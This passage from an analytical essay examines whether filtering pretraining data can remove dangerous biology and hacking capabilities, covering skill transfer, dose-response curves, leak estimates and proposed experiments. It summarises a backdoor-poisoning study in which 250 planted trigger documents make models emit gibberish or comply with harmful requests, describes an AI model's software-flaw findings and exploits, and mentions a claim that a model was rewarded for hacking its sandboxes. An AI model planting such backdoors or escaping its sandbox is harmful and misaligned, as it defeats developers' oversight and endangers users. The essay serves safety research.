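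The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models provide some indirect evidence from pretraining. They did no better than guessing on the cloze biology test, so if they inferred any of the missing biology, it was too little for the test to detect. However, nobody counted the hints that remained in the training data, and the broad word list probably removed many other hints along with the facts. A larger model, or one that reasons in writing, might also have inferred more from the hints that remained.

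### Counting the hints

An experiment could settle much of this by controlling how many hints the training text contains. The experimenter would have to invent the subject, because no one can be sure of having deleted every statement of a real fact from trillions of tokens. For example, the experimenter could make up 900 dyes, each of which needs one of eight substances to fix it to cloth. The training text would state the right substance for 100 of the dyes, to check that the model can learn such facts at all, but would never state it for the other 800.

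Those 800 dyes fall into eight groups of 100, with between zero and seven hints for each dye. Each hint rules out one wrong substance, for example by mentioning that Velmar blue washes out of cloth treated with iron. Someone who had read and remembered k different hints could do no better on average than

best possible accuracy = 1 / (8 − k)

The formula gives the highest score to expect for each group, which is 12.5% with no hints, 25% with four, 50% with six and 100% with seven. The experimenter can therefore tell a model that fails to combine the evidence from one that never had enough evidence. With 100 dyes in a group, a model that only guessed would score between about 6% and 19% in most tests.

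The experimenter would scatter the hints through ordinary pretraining text, in varied wording, and train models of several sizes from scratch. A second set of models would train on a corpus without hints, in which the same 800 dyes appear just as often but only in sentences about colour or price. The experimenter would have to vary the number of different hints separately from the number of times each one appears, since a model may need to train on a hint many times before it learns it. Each model would answer once immediately and once after reasoning in writing.

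If even the largest models did no better with seven hints than with none, deleting direct statements would probably be enough for facts of this kind. If scores rose towards the ceiling as models grew, a developer would have to find and delete hints too. A harder version could require models to work out several hidden facts for one recipe, which would be closer to a dangerous procedure.

Sobotka's study already has some of these features, including ordinary pretraining text and a comparison without hints. But its main experiments used a single density of evidence and tested resemblance rather than a fact that the evidence fully determines.

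Experiments on small models might give false reassurance. In *Physics of Language Models*, models of up to 8 billion parameters could not reliably answer a two-step question about birth years without written reasoning, even with all the facts in the prompt. One training run at 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000, so training on two corpora with three random seeds each would cost about $600,000 before the experimenter varied anything else.

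## Whether general skills turn into dangerous ones

The dye experiment would show whether a model can infer a missing fact. Some dangerous tasks depend more on skill than on facts, and a model can learn a skill from harmless material. A programmer who has spent years fixing other people's software already has much of the skill needed to find a security flaw in it.

The argument that filtering would do little against such skills has four steps:

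1. Some dangerous tasks consist mostly of general skills, such as programming, debugging and planning.
2. Developers train models hard on these skills because they are useful.
3. A model with these skills can apply them to a dangerous task without training on text about that task.
4. Removing text about the dangerous task therefore changes little.

There is little doubt that developers train models heavily on programming. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, for example, reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's performance on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes difficult software engineering tasks. It is less certain how much a dangerous task depends on general skill, and how well that skill carries over to the task. Both probably differ between subjects.

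### Tasks limited by facts and tasks limited by skill

A dangerous task is fact-limited if the main obstacle is information that a capable person could not easily work out. It is skill-limited if a capable person could do it by working carefully from ordinary knowledge. Opening a safe, for example, can be limited in either way. If the only way in is a long combination, being good with locks doesn't help. If the lock is badly made, a good locksmith may be able to open it without having seen that type of lock before.

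In parts of virology, what a model can do is limited by the facts it knows. Researchers usually have to measure how a particular virus behaves in a particular kind of cell, and they may report the result in only a few papers. A model that never trains on those papers can guess from related viruses, but it cannot run the experiment. The results of filtering training data fit this description. O'Brien's filtered models did no better than guessing on the cloze biology test, and Rathi and Radford's small filtered models scored around chance on medical exams even though they had trained on biology.

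Finding software flaws is closer to being limited by skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and records in a table which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The highest possible entry, 65,535, means "no slice", but the counter that numbers the slices can go higher. If someone makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one gets the number 65,535. That number then no longer distinguishes a real slice from "no slice", and the program writes data outside the memory it is supposed to use.

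A person can understand this flaw without rare facts if they know how computers store numbers and are patient enough to notice that two parts of a large program are inconsistent. Human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed it for years.

Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on undiscovered flaws because a model cannot have memorized them. But the model could still have learned the method from its training text. Mismatched number sizes are a familiar source of bugs, and the text may have included many descriptions of similar ones. The FFmpeg case is therefore good evidence that the task depends largely on general skill, but it can't show how well the model would have done without text about security.

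Writing an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw, takes more specialised knowledge than finding the flaw. In another case, Mythos Preview took full control of a machine running the FreeBSD operating system by chaining 20 fragments of the system's own code and spreading them over several network messages. Security researchers have written a lot about this technique, and it has little use outside attacks. A good programmer might reinvent it, but that would be much harder than noticing a mismatch between two numbers.

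Most dangerous abilities depend on both specialised facts and general skills. Planning a virology experiment and working out why it failed are partly general skills, while an attack on a company's network may depend on knowing which old version of a program has which flaw. The distinction still helps predict the effects of filtering. Removing specialised text should take away most of an ability limited mainly by facts, but less of one limited mainly by skill. What remains of the skill-limited ability should grow as the developer improves the model's programming. A multiple-choice test of security knowledge could therefore make a filter look more effective against hacking than it is.

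### What developers say about where hacking skill comes from

In the best-known statement supporting the argument, Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," they write. They add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

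Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 had not done so for any.

OpenAI made a similar but vaguer statement four months earlier in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), which reports that general improvements in the company's models also "translate to capability jumps" in specialised areas such as cybersecurity. Its next coding model, however, was the first that the company had directly trained to identify software flaws, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026).

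The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skill of AI models since 2023, and reportedly also sees it as increasingly a by-product of general progress. AISI describes Mythos Preview as a step up at a time when models were already improving quickly, from barely managing beginner-level tasks two years earlier to carrying out multi-stage attacks. A rise across several companies' models could result from general progress or from every company adding more security practice to its training.

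Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is more informative. Anthropic says that it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks, and that Opus 5 improved substantially at them anyway. The table compares the two with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, using results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
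|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes or worse in open-source software, share of about 830 targets | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete control in the same test, number of targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws, out of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages, share solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

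If Anthropic's account is accurate, neither Opus model practised hacking, yet the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131. This is the strongest evidence in these public statements that a model can become much better at hacking without practising it.

The results also partly fit the distinction between facts and skills. Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, as one would expect if exploiting them depends more on specialised techniques. However, Mythos 5 may be better at some kinds of hard task in general. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is also behind it in biology research, where practice at writing exploits should not matter.

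Tests of complete attacks show a smaller gap. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small networks with weak security. The early version completed one such network in eight of ten attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. Exploiting a difficult browser flaw is only one way into a network. AISI's networks also contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which take persistence and planning to find and combine.

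### Why these statements are weaker than an experiment

A developer can report what it chose to include in training, but it cannot tell from the finished model where a skill came from. Anthropic acknowledges this in its more careful documents. The system card for Opus 5 says that the model's hacking skill "likely" reflects general gains, and Anthropic uses the same word about Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model. It did not optimise either model for cyber tasks.

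The meaning of "explicitly train" is also unclear. It might mean that Mythos Preview had no security exercises, or only that it had no more of them than earlier models. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay by an outsider who calls it highly speculative, suggests that Anthropic did use reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. It points out that a sudden rise in one ability usually comes from targeted training. It also says that hacking suits this kind of training very well, because there is almost unlimited software to attack, a program can check whether an attack succeeded, and Anthropic had already built practice environments for other programming tasks.

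The results for Opus 5 weaken this explanation, because its capabilities rose sharply without deliberate practice. But they don't rule it out, because the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could come from practice that only Mythos 5 had. Even *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* gives general skill an important role. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until a model sometimes succeeds, and the essay suggests that programming skill provides those first successes. Another critic argues in *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes* that training may have accidentally rewarded hacking, which would make Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview misleading.

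A more basic problem for anyone interested in filtering is that avoiding training on cyber tasks is different from removing text about cyberattacks. The system card for Opus 5 says that Anthropic used several methods to clean and filter the training data, but not that it removed writing about security. The model probably trained on many public descriptions of flaws and exploits. Its results are therefore evidence that a model can improve greatly at hacking without practicing it, but they don't show what would have happened without the text.

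The amount of such text also changes from one model to the next. Opus 5 has a knowledge cut-off of May 2026, a month after Anthropic published detailed accounts of exploits that Mythos Preview had written. Any gains in the newer model could come partly from newer security writing. The models may also differ in size, other training data and training time, and Anthropic does not publish enough to separate these causes.

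It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model got better at hacking through direct training on software flaws or through improved general skills. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 77.6% of a set of hacking exercises, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The newer model also rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests general work at a computer's command line, a skill the hacking exercises also require. But it hardly improved on SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, going from 56.4% to 56.8%. The figures can support either explanation, depending on which test is used to measure general skill.

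Another comparison in OpenAI's table is weak evidence against the transfer of general skills to dangerous ones. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 that the company optimised further for programming, scored 67.4% on the hacking exercises, while the ordinary version scored 67.7%. The evidence is weak because the extra training made little difference to the programming tests either.

Comparing different companies' models is no better a test of whether general skills turn into dangerous ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. The two models could have reached similar scores in different ways, particularly as OpenAI had begun training models directly on software flaws a few months earlier.

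### Controlled evidence on transfer

Experiments can isolate transfer by changing one kind of text and keeping the rest of the training the same. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) did this with computer code, though it measured ordinary abilities rather than dangerous ones. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, and programming about twelvefold.

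These results confirm that training on code helps with tasks that do not look like programming, though they suggest that transfer to distant tasks is modest, at least in models of up to a few billion parameters. Finding software flaws is much closer to ordinary programming than answering questions in English is, so one would expect more transfer to it, but this experiment did not measure that.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents from which models learn to reason, using influence functions to estimate how much each of several million training documents affected the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For simple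 mathematical problems, the same documents tended to help with many questions of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated a procedure, for example with a formula or code, and they usually did not contain the answer.

If dangerous skills work in the same way, a filter for dangerous answers will catch the documents that teach facts but miss many that teach procedures. A page on how to trace a value through a program might help a model learn to hack without mentioning security. However, the study's results are only estimates, and they cover only simple mathematics and a small part of the training data. They support the general idea that models learn procedures from harmless text, but they don't show how much of any dangerous skill a model learns this way.

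Roland and colleagues come closest to testing the argument directly. They removed research papers on cybersecurity from the training data but kept ordinary code. Across the five combinations of specialist subjects they tested at 800 million parameters, the filtered models averaged a compute ratio of 0.99 on the general text they kept, including code. Filtering therefore barely reduced general ability, which is unsurprising because it removed so little text.

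The team also found that larger filtered models fell further behind on the missing subjects. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned this, so its further progress depends more on text about the subject itself.

Roland's result does not clearly contradict the argument from general skills, because the measure was loss on specialist text, which for cybersecurity meant research papers. Predicting a security paper requires knowing names, terms and published results. A model could be bad at this and still detect that a counter in FFmpeg does not fit in its table. The result is good evidence that a filter can withhold knowledge of cybersecurity as a field of research, but much weaker evidence that it can remove the ability to break into a computer. The team warns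 that when harmful and useful capabilities overlap heavily, there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

Transfer also seems to occur outside programming. Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in 2026 that training on harmless-looking examples can raise a model's scores on harmful chemistry tasks. Similarly, protein models may learn something about viral proteins from non-viral ones.

Reinforcement learning needs its own experiment because recent models get much of their programming skill from it. An experimenter could use it to train two copies of the same pretrained model, one on fixing bugs unrelated to security and the other on mathematics, with equal computing power. Both copies would be tested on hacking tasks before and after training. If the programming copy improved much more, the likely reason would be its training on harmless programming. If both improved equally, the cause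 would more likely be something they had in common, such as learning to persist through a long problem.

### Separating direct learning from transfer

An experimenter can measure the effect of filtering with two models, but needs four to explain it. In this two-by-two factorial design, the models differ in whether they trained on specialised text and whether they trained on general text about the skills behind it. All four would have the same size and the same number of training tokens, with unrelated text replacing whatever was left out.

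The table gives invented results for two such experiments. In one, the specialised text is about computer attacks and the general text is about programming. In the other, the specialised text is virology papers and the general text is other biology. Each score is the share of test tasks that the model completes.

| Text included in training | Hacking test (invented) | Virology test (invented) |
|---|---|---|
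| Neither kind | 2% | 2% |
| Specialised text only | 6% | 34% |
| General text only | 30% | 5% |
| Both kinds | 50% | 45% |

Three subtractions separate the causes:

direct learning = specialised only − neither

transfer = general only − neither

interaction = both − specialised only − general only + neither

For hacking, direct learning adds 6 − 2 = 4 points and transfer adds 30 − 2 = 28 points. If the two effects were additive, a model trained on both kinds of text would score 2 + 4 + 28 = 34%. It scores 50%, so the interaction is 16 points. In this invented case, a model learns much more from a description of an attack if it can already program.

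For virology, direct learning accounts for 32 points, transfer for 3 and their interaction for 8. Some knowledge of biology helps the model learn from the papers but cannot replace them.

The effect of filtering is the difference in score between the model trained on both kinds of text and the one trained on general text alone. In the virology experiment, filtering lowers the score from 45% to 5%, which removes almost all of the measured ability. In the hacking experiment, it lowers the score from 50% to 30%. That drop might be worth having, but a model that completes 30% of the tasks could still be dangerous.

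An experimenter who trained only one pair of models could easily be misled. Without programming text, removing the attack text lowers the hacking score by only 4 points, so attack text would seem hardly to matter. With programming text, removing the attack text lowers the score by 20 points, but that comparison doesn't show why the score is still as high as 30%. That 30% could come from programming, from leakage or from shortcuts in the test. The model trained on neither kind of text helps to tell these apart, because if it also scored 30%, programming would not be the explanation.

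The interaction is the hardest of the three to measure, because it combines the errors of four scores. With 200 independent test tasks for each model, the 16-point interaction would have a standard error of about 5 points, before allowing for differences between training runs. Its sign can also depend on the scale. Attack text raises the score of the model that can program by more points (20 against 4), but it raises the other model's score by a larger factor (3 against 1.7). An experimenter should therefore choose the scale beforehand. The comparison between 50% and 30%, which matters most to a developer, has the same sign on either scale.

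Only some of the four models exist in published work. Roland's experiment includes models trained with and without cybersecurity papers, but all of them trained on code. Aryabumi's compares models trained with and without code, but it does not vary the security text or test hacking. Completing the design with models large enough to break into real software would be expensive. A cheaper version could use small models and simple tasks, such as finding planted mistakes in twenty-line programs, and treat one kind of mistake as the forbidden subject.

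The experimenter would also have to decide which text counts as programming and which counts as attacks. Public code is full of routine maintenance notes such as "fix crash when the file is too long", next to the faulty lines and their replacements. A filter for hacking text would probably pass these notes, yet each one shows what a flaw looks like. Counting them as programming text would increase the measured transfer. If they were counted as attack text, the same skill would appear as direct learning, and a developer who acted on that result would have to remove a large amount of useful code. It would be better to run the experiment both ways, since the difference between the results would show how much hacking skill comes from these routine fixes.

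## How much text is needed, and of what quality

Routine bug-fix notes matter a lot if a model can learn a dangerous skill from a few hundred short examples, but hardly at all if it needs thousands of detailed accounts of attacks. The question of how much text is enough arises for every filter, because some forget-domain text always gets through.

A dose-response curve shows how a drug's effect changes with the amount taken. For training data, the dose is the amount of relevant text and the response is the model's score on a test. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), a study of small models trained on Wikipedia, applies this idea to single facts by measuring how recall of a fact improves with the number of times it has appeared in the training data. The study takes this approach because there may be no clear moment at which a model learns a fact.

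If a dangerous capability rises steadily with the amount of harmful text in the training data, every improvement to a developer's filter helps somewhat. If the capability stays flat and then jumps, the developer only has to keep the amount of harmful text below the level where the jump occurs.

### What makes up a dose

A dose of training data has four parts:

- the number of distinct documents that contain the material
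- the number of times the model trains on each document
- the share of the whole training set that these documents make up
- the point in training at which they appear.

It is hard to change the number of documents, their share of the training data, or the total amount of data without also changing one of the other two. For example, a thousand documents are 0.1% of a collection of a million and 0.001% of a collection of 100 million. If a model learns less from them in the larger collection, the cause could be their smaller share or the longer training on other text.

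Researchers often combine the first two parts into a number of exposures, which is how many times the model is trained on a fact in any wording. A thousand exposures can take fewer than a thousand passes through the data, because a large collection can contain a well-known fact many times.

### How often a fact must appear

For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), researchers counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question in several quizzes. Models of up to 176 billion parameters answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the link was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

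That estimate is now out of date, and models have improved greatly since. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the later research, concludes that scaling has raised average performance but that models still fail on rarely mentioned knowledge. This helps filtering, because much dangerous knowledge is already rare.

Document counts measure exposure only roughly, because a document can mention a virus and a laboratory without stating what the laboratory found. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes models with 1 million to 500 million parameters that were trained on biographies of up to 10 million invented people and saw each fact 1,000 times. No model stored more than 2.3 bits of information per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.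 The models recalled the facts nearly perfectly when the biographies held no more than about 1.8 bits per parameter.

By that measure, a million facts of 20 bits each would fit into a model of about 11 million parameters. Limited storage alone is therefore unlikely to keep a model with billions of parameters from learning virology. A more likely obstacle is that the model is trained on each fact too few times.

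In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers mixed invented facts into the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, climbing quickly up to about 300 and levelling off near 1,000. According to the paper, the models learned much faster than document counts had suggested, possibly because those counts included documents that mentioned a subject without stating the fact. A developer who relied on the older counts could overestimate how much leakage is safe.

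If accuracy follows a logarithmic curve, each tenfold cut in a model's exposures to a fact lowers its accuracy by the same number of points. If a fact appears 1,000 times, a filter that catches 90% of the appearances leaves 100, and one that catches 99% leaves 10. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% therefore lowers accuracy as much as the first 90% did. If the fact appears 10,000 times, catching 90% of them may achieve nothing, because the model can still learn the fact from the remaining 1,000.

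### When a model learns almost nothing

Other experiments found a jump instead of a smooth rise. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with educational web pages and varied the share of biographies. Models with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, remembered almost none when biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Their accuracy began to climb only above 30%. For models with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 80% when the share of biographies increased from 30% to 40%.

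Longer training did not help much. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still remembered almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The models in *Physics of Language Models* had learned nearly everything after about 1,000 exposures, but they were trained only on biographies.

Gu's team explain the difference by competition for space. A model has a limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it reduces the average loss most. Suppose that the best possible loss on web text for a model of size M is

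L(M) = C + A × M^(−α)

where C, A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by αA × M^(−α−1). Spent on a fact that makes up a fraction f of the training examples, it lowers the loss by about f. The model should therefore learn the fact only if f is larger, which gives a threshold frequency:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(1+α)

To test this formula, the researchers varied how often different groups of biographies appeared in the training data and looked for the rarest group that models of each size could learn. The minimum frequency needed was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, reasonably close to the exponent of 1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

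The jump also appeared when the team tested a simple skill, calculating the slope between two points. The team took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of the calculation. Small models learned to do it only when the examples were frequent enough or the model was large enough. Calculating a slope is far simpler than finding a software flaw, but this is some evidence that skills can have thresholds too.

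If dangerous facts behave like this, a filter only has to make each fact rarer than the threshold. However, the facts in a real subject differ in difficulty and frequency, so they will not all cross the threshold together. A test that covers the whole subject could then show a gradual rise even if every fact had a sharp threshold, which may partly explain why other studies found smooth curves. Gu and colleagues also warn that a small model's results on a small specialist collection may not predict what a larger model will learn from it, so a leak that teaches a small test model nothing could still teach the full-sized model a lot.

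In one of their experiments, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers discarded nearly half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, accuracy rose to about 40%. When they discarded slightly fewer, accuracy was almost zero. The same number of leaked tokens can therefore be harmless if spread over many facts but harmful if concentrated on a few.

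### Whether the count or the share matters

Training sets for large models are so big that even a serious leak of dangerous material is a tiny share of the text. This offers protection only if what a model learns depends on the share of dangerous documents rather than their number.

The clearest evidence that the number of documents matters comes from research on sabotage. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many planted documents it takes to create one. Each planted document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write gibberish whenever a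 prompt contained the trigger.

The researchers trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each combination of settings. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, or about 420,000 tokens, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers also fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of planted documents again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

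The planted documents all teach the same rule, and the trigger appears nowhere else, so no other text interferes with it. Following the rule also takes no new ability. Any model can write gibberish, and in a second experiment the trigger made a model switch to German, which it already knew. These results therefore don't show that 250 virology papers are enough to teach a model virology.

Virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and a document that teaches one of them may not help with the others. If 1,000 unrelated facts each needed 250 documents, and each document covered only one fact, a model would need 250,000 documents. Leaked papers also teach a model less per document than planted ones, because nobody wrote them for training. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

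The idea that the count matters more than the share could still carry over, even if the number 250 does not. Gu's thresholds depend on the share of the text that a fact makes up, but they imply a roughly constant count when developers increase the training text along with the model, as they usually do. If both grow tenfold, Gu's measured threshold falls 14-fold as a share, while the number of tokens rises tenfold, so the number of exposures that a fact needs falls by only about 30%.

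The two studies are harder to reconcile when the model stays the same size. Souly's team gave models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters between half and twice the usual amount of clean text, and the attack worked about equally well whatever the amount. The studies might differ because training content competes for the model's capacity, and a single rule takes up hardly any, whereas hundreds of thousands of biographies take up a lot. Dilution does seem to help against memorization. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study how language models memorize text, supports reducing memorization by making sensitive text a smaller share of the data and by controlling when in training it appears.

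A cautious developer should not count on a large training set to make a leak harmless. Adding harmless text reduces the leak's share of the training set but doesn't remove any of its documents. Developers also usually train larger models on larger training sets, and a larger model needs a smaller share to learn from.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford measured how much less effective a filter becomes when it misses text. They randomly flipped some of the decisions of their best token classifier, whose labels differed from their reference labels on 11% of tokens, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones were removed. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of error.

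Small increases in error weakened the filter sharply at first, while later increases mattered less. The compute slowdown, which measures how far the filter sets a model back in medicine, followed a power law in the error rate. Under a power law, what counts is the factor by which the error grows. If a is the classifier's original accuracy and r is the share of flipped decisions,

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

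With a = 0.89, flipping 10% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%, a factor of 1.7. Going from 40% to 50% flipped raises it from 42.2% to 50%, a factor of only 1.2. This resembles the logarithmic curve for facts, where the last few appearances that a filter removes matter as much as the many it removed before them.

Random errors are probably a mild test, because a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of passage every time, such as text that uses slang or old names for a disease. A filter that misses 10% of medical text would still remove most of the text on every topic if its errors were spread evenly, but the same number of errors concentrated in one topic could leave almost all of that topic's text in the training data.

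A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, but this removes much more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that such aggressive filters become more usable as models grow. Their filters, which targeted medical text, removed nearly all of it and most of the other text, but a large enough model could learn the other subjects from what was left. As compute increased, models trained on heavily filtered data came closer to the team's goal of being bad at medicine and good at everything else.

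The more aggressive filters also made the models worse at non-medical text at every size tested, so a developer would have to use extra compute to recover the lost ability. The argument that bad classifiers can make good filters assumes almost unlimited compute and extrapolates from models of at most 521 million parameters. It also holds only if the classifier scores most dangerous text higher than most harmless text.

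### When in training the text appears

The strongest evidence on when to filter comes from Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering was ten times less effective when they left the first 40% of training unfiltered. They also tried other starting points and conclude that filtering early matters most.

However, the experiment does not quite show this, because starting the filter late also increases the amount of medical text the model trains on. A model that trains without a filter for the first 40% of its text sees roughly 40% of all the medical tokens, many times more than a good filter would let through. To isolate timing, an experimenter would have to compare that model with one that trains on unfiltered text only for the last 40%, so that both see the same number of medical tokens at different times.

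O'Brien and colleagues varied the filter in pretraining and annealing separately, but every filtered model they trained through both stages used filtered data in each. Their results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer filtered the data for only one stage.

The backdoor experiments offer some evidence that the effects of early exposure fade. Once the German trigger worked almost every time, Souly's team continued training on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger gradually became less reliable, and how quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents. A fact from a leaked paper might fade in the same way if nothing later in training repeats it.

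The model also needed more planted documents when many of them fell into the same training batch. The team suspect that a model has to adjust its parameters a certain number of times in succession to learn the behaviour, and it adjusts them only once per batch, however many planted documents the batch contains. If so, leaked documents scattered through the training data may affect the model at least as much as the same documents bunched together.

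### Textbooks, papers, forums and synthetic text

The number of tokens is a poor measure of a dose of training data if a model learns more from some text than from other text. Textbooks explain settled knowledge and often repeat it in exercises. Research papers contain newer and more specific results, but may state each one only a few times and leave out the background needed to understand it. Forum posts contain more mistakes, but can explain why a procedure fails in practice, which papers often omit. Synthetic text, written by a language model, can restate one fact in many ways.

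A fair comparison of different kinds of text would train identical models on equal amounts of each kind, covering the same facts. None of these studies did this for a dangerous subject. The annealing text in *Deep Ignorance* contained 11.45 billion tokens of academic text, 3.68 billion from Wikipedia and 1.41 billion from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. But *Deep Ignorance* always used these sources together, so its results don't show which of them gave the baseline model its knowledge of biology.

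The study's two annealing filters provide evidence about relevance. The weak filter removed about half as many documents as the strong one, so it kept almost 4 million documents that contained virology terms but that the classifier had labeled harmless. If these were of average length, they held about 2.2 billion tokens, roughly 15 times as many as the WMDP papers. The team also added more documents of the same kind to replace those the weak filter removed.

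The extra text made no clear difference to biology scores, as the small gaps between the two models could be due to chance. The model apparently learned few of the tested facts from billions of tokens that share the vocabulary of dangerous biology. The result is not conclusive, because both models were pretrained with the same strict filter, and the extra documents might have had more effect on a model with more background knowledge.

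A useful further test would be to weaken the filter until the biology score starts to rise. O'Brien's team have already released a suitable fifth filtered model, which used the looser classifier threshold of 0.5 in both stages. Their table of filtering results leaves out this model, but anyone could download and test it.

The form of the text can matter even when the facts are the same. Gu's team continued training a 410-million-parameter model on text that was one-tenth Wikipedia biographies. They then rewrote some of the biographies as bare lists of name, birth date and occupation, and added these lists to the training text. When the lists equaled 10% of the biographies' tokens, the model learned about four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned about 20 times as many. The lists leave out explanations but contain far more facts per token than the articles.

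This suggests that a short summary table could be more dangerous than a long paper, and that a developer should not judge a leak by its length alone. It also means that the order of data preparation matters, because developers increasingly have language models rephrase their best documents several times so that a model learns more from them. If a developer filters before rephrasing, any dangerous document that the filter missed could appear in the training data in several wordings. Running the filter again on the rephrased text would catch some of these copies.

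Synthetic text does not always have the intended effect. O'Brien's team added false biology papers during annealing, and this raised biology scores.

### How much text leaks through

The size of a leak follows from three numbers:

leaked tokens = tokens in the collection × share that is dangerous × (1 − recall)

Nobody knows exactly what share of documents is dangerous, but the figures in *Deep Ignorance* allow a rough estimate. The word list flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, and a language model classified about 11% of a sample of flagged web pages as containing the target knowledge. Multiplying the two gives 0.93% of all documents. The word list also missed some dangerous documents, so about 1% is a reasonable guess. The table shows the resulting leak for a collection the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance* and for one 20 times larger.

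| Recall of the filter | Leak from 500 billion tokens | Leak from 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 million | 10 billion |
| 98% | 100 million | 2 billion |
| 99.9% | 5 million | 100 million |

If the risk depends only on the share of training text that is dangerous, both developers can use the same filter. If it depends on the number of dangerous documents, the developer with the larger collection needs a filter that catches 99.9% of them to be as safe as the other is with one that catches 98%.

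The number of exposures per fact depends on how many facts the leak covers. O'Brien's pretraining documents average about 1,200 tokens, so a leak of 100 million tokens is roughly 80,000 documents. If each document states five relevant facts, the leak contains 400,000 statements. If these are spread evenly over 10,000 facts, the model is exposed to each fact 40 times, which is near the bottom of the curve for invented facts. With only 1,000 facts, the number rises to 400, which is past the steepest part of the curve.

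By this estimate, O'Brien's filtered models may have trained on about 100 million tokens of leaked text, yet the strongly filtered one did no better than guessing on the cloze test. The leaked text was probably of little use for learning virology. A document passed the word list only if it contained fewer than two of some 6,000 technical terms, and it is hard to describe a virology experiment in detail with so few. The estimate may also be too high, since the language model probably applied a broader definition of relevant knowledge than the test did.

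The same filter could do worse on a multilingual collection, since its word list, like O'Brien's web pages, was in English. It could miss detailed papers in other languages, which would teach a model far more per token than a passing mention in a news report.

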